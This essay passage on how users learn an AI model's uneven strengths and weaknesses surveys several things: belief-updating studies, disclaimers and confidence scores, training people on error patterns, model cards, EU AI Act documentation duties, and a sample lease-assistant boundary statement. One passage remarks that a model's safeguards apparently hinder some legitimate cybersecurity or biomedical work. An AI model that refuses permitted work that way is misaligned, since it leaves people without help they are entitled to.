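Users' experience with an AI model on one kind of task also affects what they expect from it on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and learned the right answer after every trial.

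Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict for real models, whose scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But people may carry over too much. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

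### Warnings, error rates and scores by category

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every request, so it can't help a user decide which requests to make. At best it lowers trust in every answer equally, which would reduce overreliance on bad answers but also make people reject more good ones.

Even an exact overall error rate may not change how much people rely on a tool by much. Participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. Their actual bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their own skill. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents when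 the success rate fell from 90% to 50%.

Gans wants providers to publish success rates for separate kinds of work, which would at least give users a reason to treat requests differently. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people can learn such rates from experience. They made two groups of mathematics problems and labelled them by colour. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded.

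How the researchers presented the AI made a large difference. For some participants, it had a name, typed out its answers letter by letter, and was described in a way that made it sound like an active helper. Of these, 55% settled on the best policy and 34% chose the AI for both colours. Among those who saw the same AI presented as a neutral "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. With only 117 participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, this is better evidence than a survey of trust, because it measures whether people put the boundary in the right place. It also suggests that a chatbot's friendly manner can make a published table of scores harder to use.

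### Examples of failure and training

Examples of failure are more vivid than percentages, but users may draw the wrong lesson from a single example. In Vafa's data, people usually saw no connection between two random questions, so a warning that a chatbot once misread a poem would probably not affect how they used it for invoices. The parenting experiment shows the opposite risk, that a strange example makes people avoid a tool altogether. An example is more useful if it illustrates a pattern users can apply to other requests.

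Researchers have tried teaching people such patterns. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find kinds of exam question on which GPT-3.5 did badly, and taught people to recognise them. The lessons did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) that someone may correctly decide not to trust the model and then get the question wrong on their own. They repeated the lessons with 20 people, but instead measured how well participants could tell whether the model would succeed.

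Eighteen of the 20 got better at this. The results for individual subjects were much more mixed:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Computer science (school level) | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have got worse on some subjects because they applied the patterns they had learned to questions that didn't fit. A rule like "don't use the model for logic puzzles" is useful only to someone who can tell what counts as a logic puzzle. The overall improvement may be partly due to practice, since everyone answered the same 20 questions before and after training. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, but those without graduate training in computer science improved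 more, by 20 percentage points compared with 11, which is encouraging for ordinary users.

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit it divided by the number of right ones. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, they looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A GPT-4o user therefore has only one pattern to learn, but almost 89% of the model's errors don't fit it. Teaching users these patterns may therefore protect them less as models improve, unless the remaining errors form new patterns that people can recognise.

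### Confidence shown with each answer

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence level next to each answer can vary from request to request, but it doesn't always separate right answers from wrong ones. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of natural science experiments and found that their stated confidence did not track their accuracy. People's difficulty ratings for each prediction did track the models' accuracy.

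A user who went by human difficulty would therefore have made better predictions here than one who went by the model's stated confidence. But human difficulty was misleading for Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems. It would be bad general advice to tell users either to rely on their own sense of difficulty or to ignore it, so the product's developer has to find out which is better for the work at hand. The developer could also show users an estimate from a separately trained assessor instead of the model's own.

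Explaining an answer can also help people judge it, but Stringham and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led users to trust a model's predictions when they shouldn't have.

### What model cards and system cards offer

Developers publish most of what they say about a model's limits in documents called model cards or system cards. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), model cards are supposed to provide essential information, including known limitations.

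Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which contains results from May 2026, describes the model as well suited to "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes". An office can't tell from this very broad assigned scope whether a particular program or process is too hard for the model. For known limitations, the card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, an older model whose results date from December 2025. Some limitations may well be the same, but without an updated list, users have to guess which ones remain.

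The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes several claims about what the models can and can't do. Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2 in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new version, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives developers practical advice. The table shows how far statements from these documents apply to a particular request.

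| Statement | Source | Can a user apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving | System card, 5.1 | No. It compares the model with others and gives no success rate |
| Fable's safeguards prevent certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | System card, 5.1 | Partly. A user can recognise a biology question but not which ones the safeguards will stop |
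| The model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | Launch page, 5.2 | No. It is one success, on a job few users have |
| A turn may end before the work is done | Developer guide, 5.2 | Yes, after it happens |
| A coding agent may repeat existing code instead of merging it | Developer guide, 5.2 | Yes, if the user reads the code |

The clearest limit described in the summary is Fable's safeguards, but they concern what Fable will refuse, not what it does badly. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic invites organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This implies that Fable's safeguards hinder some legitimate work.

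The developer guide is the most practical of the three documents because it starts from symptoms a developer can see and directs readers to the section for each one. However, it doesn't help anyone predict a failure.

System cards also have a different main purpose. The section headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the newer system card, include biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and agentic safety. These topics bear on whether a developer should release a model and with what protections, which matters a great deal to regulators and security researchers but is of little use to a tenant who wants a lease explained.

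### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to developers who intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must give these developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

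Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, its acceptable use policies, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about its training data. The list does not include success rates or known failures, so a maker could supply every item without giving developers a measured boundary for any task. The maker would still have the broader duty to explain limitations, but the Act doesn't specify how precise the explanation has to be. Article 53 requires makers to give this documentation to developers, but not to the people who use the developers' products.

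A developer often has a better chance of finding the boundary than the model's maker. The developer of a railway's refund chatbot chooses its prompt, tools and database, knows which emails arrive and in what proportions, and hears about it when a passenger gets a wrong answer. The maker can't test every product its customers might build, and the model's success rate for customer service in general could be far from its rate for this railway's refunds. But the maker knows what the training data lack, can see the same failure appear in many products, and knows when it has changed the model. A developer who doesn't hear about a change may keep publishing an outdated boundary.

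### Published jaggedness profiles

Morris and colleagues want makers to publish a jaggedness profile for each model, a chart with one bar per ability or skill showing how far the model is above or below the human average. They suggest including profiles in system cards so that users can compare models and decide how far to trust each one for different kinds of work. An AI agent delegating part of a job could also read several profiles and pick the model that is strongest in the relevant skill.

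They also suggest comparing this measured profile with perceived jaggedness, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that users experience. If the two differ markedly, users may be writing poor prompts, the interface may be getting in their way, or the benchmarks may not resemble real work. Depending on the cause, a developer could train users, redesign the product or replace the tests.

Researchers could measure perceived jaggedness by asking users how often they expect a model to succeed at each kind of work, as Biswas and colleagues did. Their results suggest that users will usually think a model's abilities are more even than they are. People who carry beliefs about the model from one task to the next, and adjust them too slowly on the new task, will tend to expect too much where the model is weak and too little where it is strong. Using the model more may correct this only slowly.

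Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may confuse people, and think it may take both public education and careful design to make them useful. The comparison with people is one likely source of confusion. In their example, Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on visual puzzles but gets a quarter of them wrong. A user who needs 95% of answers to be right could easily take a tall bar on the profile to mean that the model is safe to use. A chart of success rates would avoid that mistake, but it would not show where the model differs from people. Morris and colleagues also note that a profile of the whole deployed system may matter more in practice than a profile of the model alone.

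### A sample statement for a contract assistant

A developer could instead publish a short statement about one product and one kind of work. The following one is for an invented assistant that a law firm uses to review leases:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | List every termination clause in a commercial lease, with its notice period |
| Set-up | Lease Assistant 3.2, with the model version, prompt and clause library of 2 November 2026. One attempt per lease. Users press a button and can't type their own instructions |
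| Success | A property lawyer finds no clause missing and no notice period wrong |
| Threshold | 95% |
| Inside | Leases in English of up to 30 pages, with all schedules attached |
| Outside | Everything else. On leases of 31 to 100 pages, the assistant got only 55 of 60 right |
| Tested cases | 240 leases that meet the conditions, chosen at random from the firm's past year of work. The assistant got 239 right |
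| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or as soon as any part of the set-up changes |

A useful boundary has to be recognisable before the system runs, and most of this one is. Software can count pages and identify the language. Missing schedules are harder to spot, but a lease normally names its schedules, so a clerk can compare the list with the file. The hardest condition to check is whether the document is a lease or only a licence to occupy, because even lawyers sometimes disagree about this. Participants in Stringham's study misapplied the patterns they had learned, so the firm would be wise to have the software check every condition it can rather than rely on lawyers to remember them.

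With one failure in 240 leases, the firm can be 95% confident that the assistant's average success rate on new leases like last year's is above 98%. If 12 of the 240 were for mobile phone masts and the assistant got all 12 right, its failure rate on mast leases could still be as high as 22%, so a firm about to take on a telecoms client should test more of them first. The result for longer leases is also uncertain. An assistant with a true success rate of exactly 95% would make five or more mistakes in 60 leases about 18% of the time, so "outside" here means that the firm has not shown the assistant to be good enough.

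The boundary is stable mainly because the firm has kept everything that might change it fixed. The button helps because lawyers who typed their own requests would change the set-up every time. If the model's maker withdrew the old version, the statement would immediately stop applying. To restore the 95% claim, the firm could test the new version on 59 leases and require it to get them all right. A version that failed on one lease in 240 would pass this test about 78% of the time.

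An expiry date also guards against unnecessary caution after a model improves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows mathematically that when users avoid work they believe a model does badly, they get no new evidence about it, so an improvement can stay hidden indefinitely. Lawyers who have read that the assistant struggles with long leases will stop giving it any. When the statement expires, the firm should therefore retest the assistant on some leases of 31 to 100 pages as well, because a newer model may handle them.
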